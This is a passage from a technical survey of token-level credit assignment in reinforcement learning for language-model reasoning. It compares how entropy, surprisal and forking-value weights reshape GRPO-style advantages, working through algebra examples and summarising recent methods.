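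$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ is the coverage coefficient: the largest factor by which the new policy takes some action in some state more often than the policy that produced the data. The cost of seeing only totals therefore grows polynomially with the number of steps. Many researchers had expected it to grow exponentially.

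This is less reassuring for long chains of thought. To keep the error bound fixed, $n$ has to grow with $H^3$, which is $10^{12}$ for 10,000 tokens. The bound is an upper limit, so the $n$ actually needed may be far smaller. The coverage condition is a bigger problem. In text the state is the entire prefix, so covering the last state means covering the whole response, unlike in a board game, where many sequences of moves lead to the same position. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for training on individual tokens. If a new policy makes each token of some 10,000-token response just 0.1% more likely, the response becomes about 22,000 times more likely, and $C$ is at least that large.

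*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a different conclusion for learning to check a chain of $n$ steps. Outcome labels require about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as step labels, or 6.7 times as many for 20 steps. For 10,000 steps the factor is about 1,100, so a polynomial increase can still be very large. Neither result settles the matter for GRPO, which continually samples new responses and doesn't fit step rewards.

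Jia and colleagues also prove that using any policy's advantages as step rewards does not change which policy is best, because the advantages along a response telescope to its reward minus a constant. They show that action values have no such guarantee, and that training on them can lead to a worse policy.

### Which token weights keep the direction of the update

Most proposals for finer credit keep the response advantage and multiply it by a token weight:

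$$\tilde A_t = w_t\, A, \qquad w_t \ge 0$$

What this does to the average update depends on the information that goes into the weight. Suppose first that the weight depends only on the prefix, as entropy does. It is then fixed before the model draws the token, and one can take it outside the average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(s_t)(R - V_1)\, g_t \mid s_t\big] = w(s_t)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta_t\, g_t \mid s_t\big]$$

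At each prefix the update keeps its direction and only changes in size.

The weight may also depend on whether the response was correct. Let $w_1$ be the weight in a correct response and $w_0$ the weight at the same prefix in a wrong one. The credit is then $w_1(1 - V_1)$ or $-w_0 V_1$. Because there are only two possible outcomes, one can write this as a constant plus a multiple of $R$:

$$-w_0 V_1 + \big[w_1(1 - V_1) + w_0 V_1\big]\,R$$

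The constant drops out like any baseline, leaving the correct update at that prefix multiplied by the number in brackets. For example, Zhao and colleagues reduce the credit of correct responses in proportion to the success rate $p$ on the prompt, so $w_1 = 1 - p$ and $w_0 = 1$. The multiplier is then $1 - p + p^2$, which lies between 0.75 and 1. Dropping all failed responses ($w_0 = 0$, $w_1 = 1$) on average only multiplies the update by $1 - V_1$, but it removes the cancellation within each batch that Cheng and colleagues observed. The argument requires a reward with only two values, so it would fail with partial marks or a length penalty.

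A weight that depends on the sampled token is different. Suppose that after "factor" the model chooses between two equivalent phrasings, "this" and "it", each with probability 0.5. Success is 90% likely either way, so neither token contributes anything. Both receive an average credit of 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, which they inherit from "factor", and with equal weights the two pushes cancel. If the weight is 2 for "this" and 1 for "it", the average pushes are 0.8 and 0.4, and the update makes "this" more likely for no reason. Surprisal depends on the sampled token and can have this effect. (The importance ratio does too, but in PPO and GRPO its purpose is to correct for responses that came from an older policy.)

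Weights that depend on later tokens can also favour one of two equally good options. GRPO's division by response length is such a weight, because the length is unknown when the model samples the token. For example, two opening words might each lead to success half the time. With the first, correct responses take 1,000 tokens and wrong ones 2,000, and with the second, these lengths are swapped. Dividing by length gives tokens in shorter responses more weight, so successes count more than failures for the first word and less for the second, and the update favours the first. DAPO's averaging avoids this.

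| What the weight depends on | Example | Average update at a given prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix only | Entropy | Same direction, different size |
| Prefix and a right/wrong outcome | Smaller weights for successes on easy prompts | Same direction, different size |
| Sampled token | Surprisal | Direction can change |
| Later tokens | Response length; rank of a token's entropy within its response | Direction can change |

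A biased update is not always worse. Sullivan and Koller point out that GRPO can penalise the opening of the best response in a group if that opening usually leads to poor results. They propose dividing each token's loss by the number of responses in the group that share it. This gives rare choices extra weight, so the weight depends on the sampled token.

In one test, a small language model chose left or right four times. One path earned 1, every other path with the same first move earned −1, and all the rest earned 0.7. If the model picks at random, the first move on the best path earns an average of −0.75, so the unbiased update correctly discourages that move. The unbiased gradient only points towards the best immediate improvement of the current policy, which may lead away from the best policy overall. The model never took the best path after training with GRPO, but took it 75% of the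 time after training with the reweighted loss.

Weights that preserve the update's direction at every prefix can still change what the model learns, because all prefixes share the same parameters. Suppose increasing some parameter would improve success at one prefix at a rate of 0.3 and reduce it at another at a rate of 0.2. The correct update increases the parameter. If the weights are 1 and 2, the combined gradient is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, so the update lowers both the parameter and the expected reward. Positive weights would change only the speed of learning if each prefix had its own parameters, but in a real network they also determine which prefixes improve when their gradients conflict.

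### Normalising the weights, or adding a bonus instead

Weights also affect the size of the update. If a fifth of the tokens in a response have a weight of 1 and the rest 0.1, the average weight is 0.28. A response where half the tokens have a weight of 1 averages 0.55 and counts about twice as much. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by dividing each weight by the response's average weight. In the first response, the weights become 3.57 and 0.36, which average 1 across its tokens. Each response then gets the same total credit as it would without weighting, and only the distribution over its tokens changes.

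A small side effect is that even an entropy weight now depends on what the model writes afterwards, because the average includes the weights of later tokens. In long responses the average may vary little, making the effect slight. Keeping the total credit constant also doesn't keep the size of the update constant, because gradients tend to be larger where the model is uncertain. Nor did it guarantee stable training. In one of Li and colleagues' tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, a version that boosted important tokens without suppressing unimportant ones became unstable and scored 61% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 76% for plain GRPO.

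A scale factor that is the same for all tokens throughout training hardly matters under Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. Zhao and colleagues work out the exceptions, such as a factor that changes during training. If the trainer multiplies a steady gradient by four after 100 updates, the steps grow to at most 1.93 times their former size and then shrink back. Adam does not cancel differences in weight within a batch. If wrong responses have an average weight of 0.20 and correct ones 0.14, the balance shifts toward punishment for the whole of training.

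Some methods add a bonus to the advantage instead of multiplying it. If the bonus depends only on the prefix, it has no effect on the average update, for the same reason that a baseline has none. A bonus proportional to entropy, for example, raises the probability of whichever token the model samples, but these changes cancel when averaged over all possible samples. The bonus does change the noise in the update, and it also changes the average once the trainer takes further steps on the same batch with clipping. Li and colleagues object to additive bonuses because the total bonus grows with the length of the response and the number of uncertain tokens, so two responses with the same advantage can produce updates of very different size.

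A bonus can, however, turn a negative credit into a positive one. If a token in a failed response has an advantage of −0.2 and receives a bonus of 0.3, its probability goes up. But an entropy bonus is the same for every token that could follow a given prefix, so "factor" and "expand" would get the same amount even if one was a good choice and the other a bad one.

### The best non-negative weight

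Zhao and colleagues ask which weight brings the credit $w A$ closest to the true contribution $\delta_t$. Let $o$ be whatever the weight may depend on, such as a token's position or the rank of its entropy. For each value of $o$, the average squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta_t - wA)^2 \mid o\big] = \mathbb{E}[\delta_t^2 \mid o] - 2w\,\mathbb{E}[\delta_t A \mid o] + w^2\,\mathbb{E}[A^2 \mid o]$$

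This is a parabola in $w$, and its lowest point among the non-negative weights is

$$w^*(o) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta_t A \mid o]}{\mathbb{E}[A^2 \mid o]}\right\}$$

With $A = R - V_1$ and a weight that depends only on the prefix, the numerator reduces to the forking value, because the cross terms with other tokens' contributions average to zero, as in the variance identity. The best weight is therefore proportional to the forking value, as long as the average squared advantage is the same at the positions being compared.

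If every response has $T$ tokens and the weight can't distinguish between tokens, the best weight by least squares is $1/T$, which is Minsky's equal division.

In the algebra example, the three positions have forking values of 0, 0.16 and 0.09, and the squared advantage is always 0.25. The best weights by position are therefore 0, 0.64 and 0.36, which add up to 1. The squared errors at the three positions total 0.115 with these weights, 0.167 if each token gets a third of the advantage, and 0.5 if each gets the full advantage, as in GRPO. Yet only the full advantage produces the exact average gradient. The other two make the gradient smaller, and the best weights also give the choice of method more influence than the choice of digit.

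Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and state that their weight does not preserve unbiasedness. Their criterion minimises an upper bound on the gradient's error, and that bound ignores the size and direction of each token's gradient and whether errors at different positions cancel. Reducing a weight avoids bias only at positions where the forking value is zero. The correct average update at those positions is also zero, so the shared advantage adds only noise.

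The derivation is harder when the weight depends on the outcome and on the rank of a token's entropy within its response, as it does in their method. At a given prefix, the average contribution is $\nu_t / V_t$ in correct responses and $-\nu_t/(1 - V_t)$ in wrong ones. The best weight therefore follows the forking value divided by $V_t$ in correct responses and by $1 - V_t$ in wrong ones.

The rank also depends on later tokens. Zhao and colleagues assume that, once the prefix and the outcome are known, the length of the response and the number of more uncertain tokens still to come provide no further information about the current token's contribution. This assumption could fail if, for example, the model recovers from a poor choice only after a long stretch of uncertain tokens. They checked it on an 8-billion-parameter model before training and detected a violation only among the most uncertain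 0.25% of tokens in correct responses. Allowing for this violation would raise the share of the ideal weight held by the top 2.5% of tokens in those responses from 25% to 28%.

No non-negative weight can give "factor" positive credit in the failed response, because the response advantage is −0.5, even though the token's contribution is 0.4. The best weight for its position, 0.64, gives it a credit of −0.32. That is a sensible compromise over all failed responses, because nine out of ten of them contain "expand" at that point, with a contribution of −0.4. But a weight based only on the prefix and outcome must treat the two tokens identically in failed responses. If the weight also depended on the sampled token, it could at best reduce the penalty on "factor" to zero. To give "factor" positive credit, the trainer would need an estimate of how the chance of success changed when the model wrote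 it.

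## Entropy and surprisal as token weights

Estimating a token's contribution requires sampling extra continuations or training a value network. Many researchers settle instead for token weights computed from the next-token probabilities the model already produces. Most of these weights are based on the idea that a choice can matter only where the model might well have chosen differently.

### Where a chain of thought is uncertain

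Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025 and recorded the entropy at more than a million token positions. The entropy was below 0.01 nats at 50.64% of positions, which means the most likely token had a probability of about 99.9% or more. It was above 0.672 nats at 20% of positions, and that threshold is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens.

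The words with the highest average entropy were mostly connectives and openings, such as "wait", "however", "thus", "because", "suppose" and "assume". Word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest. Wang and colleagues call the uncertain positions forks, because a new line of reasoning often starts there. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, found the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model. Entropy was also higher in sentences that check earlier work, and in the trained model's sentences that least resembled anything the original model wrote.

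Wang and colleagues tested whether the forks (entropy above 0.672) matter by giving them their own sampling temperature. Temperature divides the model's raw scores before they become probabilities, so raising it evens out the distribution and lowering it favours the top token. Lowering it at the forks reduced accuracy on AIME much more than lowering it everywhere else. Raising it at the forks gave far better results than raising it elsewhere, where a high temperature could turn the output into nonsense.

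Part of this result would hold even if the forks had no effect on the answer. Where the model is nearly certain, lowering the temperature changes little, and raising it mostly adds tokens that don't fit. But accuracy also fell when the model chose its most probable token more often at the forks, so some of those choices probably matter. The test changed all of them at once, so it can't show which ones.

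The forks also stay mostly in the same places during training. After reinforcement learning on a 14-billion-parameter model, 87% of the top-20% positions by entropy were also in the original model's top 20%, compared with the 20% expected by chance. A weight based on entropy therefore favours much the same positions throughout training, and the original model largely determines which ones.

### Entropy weights in the algebra example

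The plainest rule makes each token's weight proportional to its entropy, and divides by the average over the response so that the weights average 1:

$$w_t = \frac{H_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{u=1}^{T} H_u}$$

Suppose the response is "So", "factor", and then the right digit, and that one wrong digit has the remaining 10% of the probability at the last position.

| | "So" | "factor" | Right digit |
|---|---|---|---|
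| Entropy | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Entropy weight | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.57 |
| Contribution δ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weight proportional to δ | 0 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

The digit gets nearly the right weight, but "So" and "factor" share the weight that should go to "factor" alone. Each was an even choice between two words, so they have the same entropy, which depends only on the probabilities. The weight on "So" only adds noise, but a long response contains many such choices of wording, and many of them are among its most uncertain tokens.

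### Masks, bonuses and rescaled advantages

Wang and colleagues used their observation to build a mask. Tokens in the top 20% by entropy keep the response advantage, and all others get a weight of 0. The mask is meant to limit the update to the forks, excluding tokens that only carry out a step the model has already chosen.

Cheng and colleagues keep every token and add a capped bonus to the advantage:

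$$\tilde A_t = A + \min\big(0.4\,H_t,\ |A|/2\big)$$

With the values Cheng and colleagues use for GRPO, if one response in four succeeds, a token with an entropy of 1 nat gets an advantage of 2.13 instead of 1.73 in the successful response. In a failed response, the bonus reaches its cap, which keeps it from turning a penalty into a reward, and the advantage shrinks from −0.58 to −0.29. The trainer treats the entropy as a fixed number, so the update doesn't reward the model for being uncertain. Cheng and colleagues want to strengthen the exploratory steps that tend to occur at uncertain positions, and they expect the bonus to fade as the model grows confident there.

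This bonus changes the average update only where the cap gives successes and failures different amounts. In the example, the gap between the credit for success and for failure grows by about 5%, from 2.31 to 2.42. When entropy is above about 2.2 nats, the cap applies to both outcomes and the gap grows by 25%.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, scale the advantage up at uncertain tokens and down at confident ones. They call the method Hindsight-Aware Policy Optimization, or HAPO. (Other papers use the names HAPO, EAPO and GTPO for different methods.) With $\mu$ and $\sigma$ for the mean and standard deviation of the entropies in the group, the rule is

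$$\tilde A_t = A + 0.2\,\text{sign}(A)\,C_t, \qquad C_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{H_t-\mu}{\sigma},\ -\frac{|A|}{2},\ \frac{|A|}{2}\right)$$

Because of the sign, an uncertain token gets a larger reward in a correct response and a larger penalty in a failed one. $C_t$ can't exceed half the advantage, and the rule applies a fifth of $C_t$, so no token's advantage changes by more than 10%. He et al. state that entropy is an upper bound on the credit a token could deserve, not an estimate of that credit.

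Entropic Advantage Policy Optimization (EAPO) can change the weights by much more. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, first convert entropy to a scale $h_t$ that runs from 0 at the batch's 10th percentile to 1 at its 90th. The weight is

$$w_t = \frac{4^{\,\text{sign}(A)\,h_t}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_u 4^{\,\text{sign}(A)\,h_u}}$$

In a correct response, the most uncertain tokens get up to four times the weight of the most confident ones, and in a failed response the order is reversed. If a fifth of the tokens have $h_t = 1$ and the rest have 0, the weights in a correct response are 2.5 for the uncertain tokens and 0.63 for the confident ones, so the uncertain fifth gets half the credit. In a failed response, the weights are 0.29 and 1.18. Each uncertain token's penalty is then 71% smaller than under GRPO, while each confident token's is only 18% larger because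 there are so many of them. Yeo and colleagues describe the method as concentrating penalties on confident tokens, but the larger change here is the reduced penalty on uncertain ones.

TIDE, by Zhang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, combines entropy with a comparison between the current model and a reference model, normally the one from which training started. The deviation at a position is

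$$d_t = 1 - \sum_a \sqrt{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s_t)}$$

It is 0 if the two models assign the same probabilities and 1 if they have no token in common. Zhang and colleagues argue that when a response succeeds, the positions where the model has moved furthest from the reference are often the new steps that made it succeed. But a model can also depart from the reference by confidently writing something false, so they multiply the deviation by the entropy, as a fraction of the highest entropy possible for a vocabulary of $|\mathcal V|$ tokens:

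$$s_t = d_t\left(\frac{H_t}{\ln|\mathcal V|}\right)^{\kappa}, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{s_t/\tau}}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_u e^{s_u/\tau}}$$

With $\tau$ at 0.5, they calculate that the largest weight in a response is at most 7.4 times the smallest. Actual weights should be much closer together. The natural logarithm of a 150,000-token vocabulary's size is 11.9, so when the model's probability is split evenly between two tokens, the normalised entropy is only 0.058. If $\kappa$ is 1, even complete divergence from the reference model at that position would raise the weight by just 12%. Reaching 7.4 would require a model that gave every token in the vocabulary equal probability.

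### Uncertain compared with what?

All of these rules except the bonus and TIDE compare a token's entropy with that of other tokens, so which tokens get credit depends on the comparison group. The 80/20 mask ranks tokens across the whole batch. Zhao and colleagues object that a long, wrong response with high entropy then keeps most of its tokens, while a correct response with low entropy can lose all of them. The mask is meant to select tokens within a response, but it also changes how much each response counts.

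The comparison is stranger in Group Token Policy Optimization (GTPO), the method of Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GTPO and GRPO-S*. They compare the token at position $t$ with the tokens at the same position in the other successful responses. If $d_t$ successful responses are at least $t$ tokens long, the token's reward in response $i$ is

$$\tilde r_{i,t} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\, d_t\, \frac{H_{i,t}}{\sum_k H_{k,t}}$$

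where $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 = 1$ keeps the total reward at each position the same as before. Suppose two responses succeed, with entropies of 0.9 and 0.1 at position 500, and both coefficients are 0.5. The two tokens then get rewards of 1.4 and 0.6 instead of 1 each. For failed responses the formula has a minus sign and uses $1/H$ in place of $H$, so with the same entropies the rewards are −0.6 and −1.4. The confident token takes the larger penalty.

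GTPO thus moves reward between responses at a given position, and only incidentally between tokens within a response. In the algebra example, all responses have the same entropy at each position, so GTPO would change nothing. In long responses, the 500th token of one derivation need not correspond to the 500th token of another. The inverse entropy is also too sensitive to small differences when half of all entropies are below 0.01. Entropies of 0.001 and 0.0001 both mean that the model was practically certain, yet the token with the lower entropy would get ten times the other's share of the extra penalty.

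Tan and colleagues also propose GRPO-S, which applies the same formulas to the average entropy of each response, so all tokens in a response still share one advantage. It gives larger rewards to correct responses with high average entropy and larger penalties to incorrect responses with low average entropy.

CreditFilter, which Zhao and colleagues published in November 2026, compares a token only with others in its own response. Let $q_t$ be the token's entropy rank divided by the length, so that it is close to 0 for the most uncertain token and 1 for the most confident. The weight is

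$$w_t = \max\big(2^{-q_t/\lambda},\ \varepsilon\big)$$

The decay parameter $\lambda$ is 0.10 in correct responses and 0.14 in wrong ones. Only correct responses have a floor, $\varepsilon = 0.1$. In a correct response of 10,000 tokens, the 1,000th most uncertain token has half the weight of the most uncertain one, and the 2,000th has a quarter. All tokens from about the 3,300th on have the floor weight. In a wrong response, the median token has a weight of 0.08 and the most confident one has 0.007. The floor makes the average weight almost the same in correct responses (0.196) as in wrong ones (0.200), and it means the routine tokens of correct responses still get a little reinforcement.

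Zhao and colleagues based the shape of the window on measurements of the fork probability, the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, $1 - \sum_j p_{t,j}^2$. In Qwen3-8B-Base, it fell roughly exponentially with the entropy rank, halving every 0.11 in rank for correct responses and every 0.155 for wrong ones. The widths of the window are rounded values from a smaller sample. Across seven other models, the halving distance ranged from 0.07 to 0.27, so the window needs fitting to each model. The distance also changed during training, doubling for wrong responses and halving for correct ones. A variant, CreditFilter-D, re-estimates both distances from every batch.

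The fork probability measures how often the model would write a different token, not whether that token would make a difference. Zhao and colleagues assume that the effect of a different token is about the same at all ranks. They also suspect that the ranking no longer identifies real forks when the model becomes uncertain everywhere, because many uncertain tokens are then choices between interchangeable wordings. They therefore gradually replace the window with equal weights as the average entropy of a batch rises from 1.5 to 3 nats.

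*Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to entropy weights in general, partly because normalising over a batch or group gives the same next-token distribution different credit depending on what else the model sampled. Ranking tokens within the response only reduces this problem, since a token's rank still depends on how uncertain the rest of the response is.

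The other objection is that entropy measures how spread out the distribution is, not how close the decision was. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.8 and a hundred others share the remaining 0.2 equally. The entropy is 1.42 nats, about twice that of an even choice between two tokens, although there is a clear favourite. The outcome isn't settled, since one draw in five lands in the long tail, but the even choice is closer. The paper proposes using the margin between the two most likely tokens, which is 0.80 in the first case and 0 in the second. The fork probability also ranks the even choice as closer, at 0.5 against 0.36. However, CreditFilter uses it only to set the width of the window and still ranks tokens by entropy.

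### Entropy or surprisal

Entropy weights treat all tokens that might follow a prefix alike. The case for surprisal is that an update has different effects depending on which token the model drew. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, work this out for the entropy of the model itself, which tends to collapse during long training runs. Responses to the same prompt then become so similar that the group offers little to compare. For a small step on a token with probability $p$, the entropy at that position changes at the rate

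$$\frac{dH}{d\eta} = -A\,\Phi(p), \qquad \Phi(p) = p(\ln p + H) - \sum_j p_j^2(\ln p_j + H)$$

In the earlier prefix, where "so" has a probability of 0.7, "but" 0.2 and "wait" 0.1, $\Phi$ is 0.14 for "so", −0.33 for "but" and −0.32 for "wait". Reinforcing "so" makes the model more certain at this point, while reinforcing either of the others makes it less certain, and penalties have the opposite effects. The entropy is 0.80 whichever word the model draws, so an entropy weight can't favour updates that increase certainty over those that reduce it, or the reverse.

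Luo and colleagues therefore select the 10% most surprising tokens among all successful responses in the batch and multiply their advantage by 1.1. An optional second part multiplies the advantage of the most surprising 10% in failed responses by 0.9, which softens their penalty. Both parts operate only while the average entropy is below 0.3 nats. Luo and colleagues aim to keep the model's entropy steady and don't offer surprisal as a measure of what a token contributed. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) has a related purpose, to keep training from suppressing useful but unlikely tokens.

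Lv and colleagues combine the two quantities. They wanted to reconcile the success of training on uncertain positions with warnings that unlikely tokens can dominate and destabilise the update. Their Relative Surprisal Index compares a token's surprisal with the entropy, which is the surprisal one would expect at that position:

$$\text{RSI}_t = 1 + \frac{\log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{H_t}$$

The index is 0 for a token as surprising as expected, close to 1 for a very predictable token, and negative for a token more surprising than expected. Training uses only tokens whose index is between −6 and an upper limit, which is 0.95, 0.9 or 0.8 for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, respectively. With a limit of 0.9 and an entropy of 0.80 nats, training uses tokens with probabilities between 0.4% and 92%.

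This selection handles the long-tail example better than entropy does. The most likely token, with a probability of 0.8, has an index of 0.84, so the 7-billion-parameter setting drops it, but it keeps both options of an even choice because their index is 0. At the other extreme, if the model gives one token a probability of 99% and samples the alternative at 1%, the sampled token has an index of about −81, and training ignores it.

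Yeo and colleagues prefer entropy because of draws like this last one. Its surprisal is 4.6, although the entropy is only 0.06, which indicates little uncertainty. Weighting by surprisal treats such a chance draw as an important decision. When they replaced entropy with surprisal in EAPO, the training reward began to fall after a few steps and eventually reached zero. They observed a similar collapse when they reproduced A3PO, a method that selects tokens by their sampled probability.

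STARE also uses surprisal but avoids this collapse, probably because its weights are close to 1. If a model solves a problem half the time, the advantages are 1 and −1, and an unlikely token that has no effect on the answer should get an average credit of 0. If EAPO's example weights of 2.5 and 0.29 were assigned by surprisal, the token would get (2.5 − 0.29)/2 = 1.1, and training would keep making useless rare tokens more likely. Entropy weights don't have this bias. STARE's weights of 1.1 and 0.9 reduce the average to 0.1, and STARE stops applying them once entropy has recovered. Luo and colleagues found that without this cutoff, a weight of 2 or more on surprising tokens in successful answers made entropy diverge.

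### Which tokens to blame for a failure

All the entropy rules favour uncertain tokens when a response succeeds, but they disagree about failures.

| Rule | Compares entropy with | Largest penalties in failed responses |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20 mask (Wang and colleagues) | The batch | Uncertain tokens |
| Capped bonus (Cheng and colleagues) | Nothing | Confident tokens |
| GTPO (Tan and colleagues) | The same position in other failures | Confident tokens |
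| HAPO (He and colleagues) | The group | Uncertain tokens |
| EAPO (Yeo and colleagues) | The batch | Confident tokens |
| TIDE (Zhang and colleagues) | The maximum for the vocabulary | Uncertain tokens close to the reference model |
| CreditFilter (Zhao and colleagues) | The same response | Uncertain tokens |

Zhao et al. blame uncertain tokens when a response fails. Their reason is that the best non-negative weight tends to be largest where the forking value is high, in both failed and correct responses, and positions where the model is certain have hardly any forking value. He et al. similarly hold that penalties at uncertain positions prune the branches that failed.

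TIDE partly follows this view. In failed responses, it replaces $d_t$ with $1 - d_t$ but still multiplies by the entropy. This concentrates the penalty on uncertain positions where the model behaved as the reference model would have, because Zhang and colleagues don't want to punish the model for trying something new.

By contrast, Tan and colleagues want the model to be less certain when it is wrong, so that it explores other ways to proceed. Yeo and colleagues support their version with an experiment on two models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They took two correct and two failed responses to each problem that the model solved 6 to 14 times in 32 attempts. In each response, they located a 32-token passage with high entropy and one with low entropy at a similar depth, then restarted the model 64 times from just before each passage.

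| Response and model | Success from before the confident passage | Success from before the uncertain passage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4B | 57.8% | 39.0% |
| Correct, 8B | 62.5% | 41.8% |
| Failed, 4B | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Failed, 8B | 3.2% | 15.9% |

When the model regenerated a response from just before a confident passage, it usually wrote almost the same text, and if the original response had failed, the new one usually failed too. When it restarted before an uncertain passage, it still had a fair chance of recovering. Yeo and colleagues conclude that training should discourage confident failures, which will otherwise recur, and preserve alternatives at uncertain positions.

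They also argue that a strong penalty at an uncertain position can narrow the choice among alternatives that the model might need. When an update lowers the score of one token, it raises the others in proportion to their probabilities. In the earlier example, a penalty on "so" with a step size of 1 adds 0.2 to the score of "but" and 0.1 to that of "wait". As a result, "but" goes from twice as likely as "wait" to 2.2 times as likely.

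But the restarts don't show that the confident passages caused the failures. The contributions from any point to the end of a failed response add up to minus the success rate at that point. Just before the confident passages, the 4-billion-parameter model had a 7% chance of success left, so those passages can't have lowered it by more than 0.07 on average. Most of the loss had already happened, so by the definition of $\delta$, the restarts suggest an earlier cause.

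Yeo and colleagues want to correct what might be called bad habits, tokens that the model almost always writes even though an alternative would succeed more often. Suppose the model writes a token 98% of the time and then always fails, while the alternative would succeed 80% of the time. The token's contribution is only 0.02 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.016, because the model would almost always have written it anyway, but switching to the alternative would raise the chance of success by 0.8. In another test, Yeo and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Wait, let me reconsider this step" before confident passages in failed responses. Success rose from 15.9% to 25.8% for the smaller model and from 10.5% to 17.4% for the larger, so better continuations existed. Penalizing the habit more heavily is reasonable if the goal is to reach them, but it will work slowly because the gradient is small where the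 model is nearly certain.

In the algebra example, each side is right about some failures. Nine out of ten failed responses contain "expand", which contributes −0.4, followed by a wrong digit that contributes only −0.1, so the uncertain choice of method is mostly to blame. In the tenth, the model chose "factor" and then wrote the wrong digit, which contributes −0.9. In a failed response, EAPO would weight "So", the method and the digit by 0.5, 0.5 and 2, which suits the tenth response but not the other nine. Plain entropy weights of 1.22, 1.22 and 0.57 put more of the blame on the method, but they put as much on "So" as on "expand".

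Training experiments have not settled the dispute. He et al. trained a 7-billion-parameter model on only one kind of token at a time, and it improved about 1.5 times faster from the uncertain tokens of failed responses than from the confident ones. Yeo et al. kept all tokens in the update of a 4-billion-parameter model but shifted the penalties from uncertain tokens to confident ones, which raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 25.4 to 31.0. The experiments used different models and also gave the confident tokens different roles. In the first, those tokens had to drive learning alone, whereas in the second they only took a larger share of the penalty while successful responses still reinforced the uncertain tokens.

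## Why uncertainty limits a token's contribution without measuring it

The case for using entropy to assign credit is that low entropy limits how much a token can contribute. When the model is almost certain of its next token, which token it samples can't make much difference to the outcome on average. He et al. prove this with information theory, and Zhao et al. prove it by splitting the forking value into two factors. Both results set only a maximum, and many uncertain tokens contribute far less.

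### What a token reveals about the outcome

He and colleagues start from hindsight. If one already knew whether the response would succeed, how would that change the probabilities of the next token? Write $h(x \mid s_t, R)$ for the probability of token $x$ among the continuations with outcome $R$. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\frac{h(x \mid s_t, R)}{\pi(x \mid s_t)} = \frac{P(R \mid s_t, x)}{P(R \mid s_t)}$$

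For a correct response, the right-hand side is $Q(s_t, x)/V_t$. In the algebra problem, half of all responses contain "factor", but nine out of ten correct ones do, so the ratio is 1.8. A ratio of 1 would mean the token made no difference.

The mutual information between the token and the outcome is the average logarithm of this ratio:

$$I_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{h(y_t \mid s_t, R)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}\right] = H_t - H(y_t \mid s_t, R)$$

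The second equality comes from splitting the logarithm into two terms. Averaging the hindsight probabilities over both outcomes gives back the policy's own probabilities, so the term with $\pi$ averages to the ordinary entropy $H_t$. The term with $h$ averages to minus the entropy that remains once the outcome is known. That remaining entropy can't be negative, so $I_t \le H_t$.

In the algebra problem, knowing the outcome doesn't help to guess whether the response began with "So" or "Thus", so all 0.693 nats of entropy remain and the information is 0. For the choice between "factor" and "expand", knowing the outcome changes an even split into a 90/10 split, which lowers the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. The information is the difference, 0.368 nats. The digit has an entropy of 0.325 nats, and the outcome determines it completely, so the information is also 0.325 nats. The entropy bound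 is therefore as loose as possible for the connective and exact for the digit.

He et al. show that the bound is exact only when the prefix and the outcome together determine the token. The digit meets this condition because the example has only one possible wrong digit. If the 10% chance of error were spread evenly over nine wrong digits, the entropy would rise to 0.545 nats, but the information would still be 0.325 nats.

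Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) introduced this approach in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, where they measured credit by the information between actions and returns. They argue that credit assignment is hard because actions carry little information about the return, a problem they call information sparsity, and not because rewards are rare.

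For text, we can calculate how sparse the information is. The three values in the algebra problem add up to 0.693 nats, the entropy of an outcome with even odds. The whole response determines the outcome, so by the chain rule of information, the values along a response add up, on average, to the outcome's entropy. This entropy can't exceed 0.693 nats, however long the response is.

Token entropies have no such limit. Wang and colleagues measured an entropy above 0.672 nats at a fifth of all positions, so the average was at least 0.134 nats. A 10,000-token response with that average would contain more than 1,300 nats of entropy, and at most about 1/1,900 of it could concern the outcome. Most of the uncertainty in a long chain of thought must therefore be about something other than whether the answer will be right.

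### How often the choice varies, and how much it matters

Zhao and colleagues reach a similar limit through the forking value. The variance of any quantity is half the average squared difference between two independent draws of it. Applied to the action values at one position, this gives

$$\nu_t = \sum_{k \lt l} (Q_k - Q_l)^2\,\pi_k\,\pi_l$$

where $\pi_k$ and $Q_k$ are the probability and the action value of token $k$. Two draws of the same token have no gap, so only pairs of different tokens count, and listing each pair once takes care of the half. The sum is therefore the chance that the draws differ, multiplied by half the average squared gap when they do:

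$$\nu_t = C_t\,\kappa_t, \qquad C_t = 1 - \sum_k \pi_k^2, \qquad \kappa_t = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_K - Q_L)^2 \mid K \ne L\big]$$

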